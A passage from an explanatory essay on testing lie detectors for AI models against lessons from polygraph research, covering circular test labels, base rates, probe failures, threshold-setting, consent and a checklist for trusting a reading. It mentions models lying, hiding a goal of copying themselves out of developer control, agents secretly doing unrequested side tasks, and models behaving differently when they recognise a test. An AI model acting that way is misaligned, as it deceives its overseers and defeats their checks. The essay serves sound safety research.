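Cooney's team addressed some of these doubts by checking whether models acted on their supposed beliefs in unfamiliar tasks, such as translation into French. This makes it less likely that a model was merely denying things out of habit. But it also means the researchers can count a test case as a lie only if they have already detected the belief by some other means, which they describe as a form of circularity. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some other method can uncover, and a detector may do worse on lies that no other method can.

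Studies of real polygraph tests have a similar weakness, because the test can affect how a case turns out. An examiner might press a suspect who failed until the suspect confesses, and the confession then counts as proof that the test was right. A guilty suspect who passes and says nothing may never appear in the study.

Testing is still useful despite this circularity, because a detector that fails on lies we can verify is unlikely to do better on lies we can't. A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. Cooney's team ask whether beliefs that one method can detect are generally easier for other methods to detect too. If they are, a test set of verified lies will be too easy.

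They consider three kinds of evidence for a belief (the model's behaviour, its internal states and how it acquired the belief) and do not think any one of them is enough. They advise checking the belief in several contexts and taking care not to create it while testing for it. To find out what a model knows, researchers sometimes write the start of its answer. Beginning with "The answer is" is probably harmless, but supplying part of the answer itself may give the model the belief the researchers are looking for.

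### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney's team distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that a detector can be one clue among several. It doesn't have to detect lying specifically, because a signal of general misbehaviour would also help auditors decide where to look. To test such a detector, researchers need to show only that a model does something harmful, not what it believes. In the example with one lie in every 1,000 replies, an auditor who read only flagged replies would find about 87 lies per 1,000 read, instead of one. Most alarms would still be false, but the detector would save a great deal of work.

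The ambitious hope is that a detector could justify confident claims about what a model believes, such as that there is less than a 5% chance that it believes it has the goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Such a claim would be valuable because a single dangerous action could be a mistake that will not recur, whereas a hidden goal suggests that the model will try again.

If an auditor concludes that a model lacks a particular goal because a detector raised no alarm, the most important figure is how often the detector misses that goal. Suppose the detector falsely flags 1% of models that don't have the goal. If the auditor starts out thinking the model is 50% likely to have it, a clear reading lowers that probability to 5% only if the detector misses no more than about 5% of models that do. If the auditor starts at 10%, the detector can miss up to about 47% of them and a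 clear reading will still lower the probability to 5%.

The second requirement is hard to meet because nobody knows how often a detector would miss a goal that a capable model had acquired on its own and was trying to hide. Cooney's team had no verified examples of this to test. They point out that a model that recognised a test might make its lies easier to detect there than in ordinary use. Testers also have much less computing power and data than the companies that train leading models, so their test models may be easier to catch. Training a system against a detector can also make the detector less reliable.

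Cooney's team concluded that the weak hope is plausible but the strong one is far from achievable. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since caught many more of the lies told by similar models, which strengthens the case for the weak hope. The obstacles to the strong hope remain, because they concern how far results from any test models apply to real ones.

### Differences between the test and the case

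A detector's error rates may vary with the people, models or circumstances being tested. The National Research Council thought laboratory studies overstated the accuracy of the polygraph, because examiners followed more uniform procedures and volunteers had little to lose. It also cited evidence that truthful people may react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or others believe they are guilty. Suppose a test catches 95% of liars and wrongly flags 1% of truthful people in general, but 10% of those in a stigmatised group. If one person in ten is lying, both in that group and outside it, someone who fails the test would usually have a 91% chance of being a liar, but only a 51% chance if they belong to the group.

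AI probes can fail when something that usually accompanies truth no longer does. For example, models normally give true answers a higher probability than false ones, so a probe may learn to detect how probable an answer is. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this by showing Llama 3.3 70B a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made the next wrong answer more likely than the right one. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell to 0.399. Some other probes passed this test, but all eight earlier probes in the study failed at least one of its three tests.

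Researchers can also make a threshold look better than it is by setting it on the test data. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their probes to monitor agents, some of which were secretly carrying out a task the user hadn't requested. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the innocent steps in the test data. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but a company would have to choose its threshold before seeing the data it would monitor, and the false-positive rate could then be quite different. Long episodes also produced false alarms unless the question put to the agent specifically mentioned a hidden side task. An investigator who doesn't know what an agent has done may not know which question to ask.

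### Consent

A person who takes a test to keep a job has little freedom to refuse it. The National Research Council listed damage to the civil liberties of wrongly flagged employees among the harms of screening, along with anxiety among staff and the loss of good applicants who fear a false result. A person can also agree to one use of a recording but not another. For example, someone might want a speech implant to write the sentences they intend to say, but not their silent counting, which one decoder picked up.

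Consent also affects what a result proves. If people can refuse a test, those with something to hide may be more likely to do so, which would lower the share of liars among those who take it. Treating a refusal as a sign of guilt would put pressure on innocent people to agree.

### Conditions for relying on a reading

Anyone who wants to act on a reading from a particular person or model should check the following:

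| Condition | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The claim is specific about whether it concerns a fact, a belief, an intention or a lie | Treating a sincere mistake as a lie, or a belief as proof of what happened |
| There is evidence for the test labels that does not come from the detector | Giving the detector credit for recognising role-play or a trained reflex |
| Simpler explanations, such as wording or familiarity, cannot account for its score | Mistaking something that accompanies belief for belief |
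| Changing the internal state changes what the system does | Attributing a belief on the basis of information the system does not use |
| The test covered people, models and situations like the present one | Relying on error rates that no longer apply |
| Researchers fixed the threshold in advance, using separate data | Underestimating false alarms |
| They report the miss rate and the false-positive rate at that threshold | Trusting an absence of alarms from a detector that misses most lies |
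| The calculation uses a realistic range of base rates | Reading a 1% false-positive rate as 99% certainty |
| Any supporting evidence has different sources of error | Counting one mistake as two pieces of evidence |
| Researchers have retested the detector since the system last changed | Using a decoder that no longer fits the system's internal states |
| The response is proportionate to the probability and the cost of being wrong | Punishing someone when the reading justifies only a closer look |
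| A person being tested has freely agreed to this use of the recording | Using a recording for a purpose the person never accepted |
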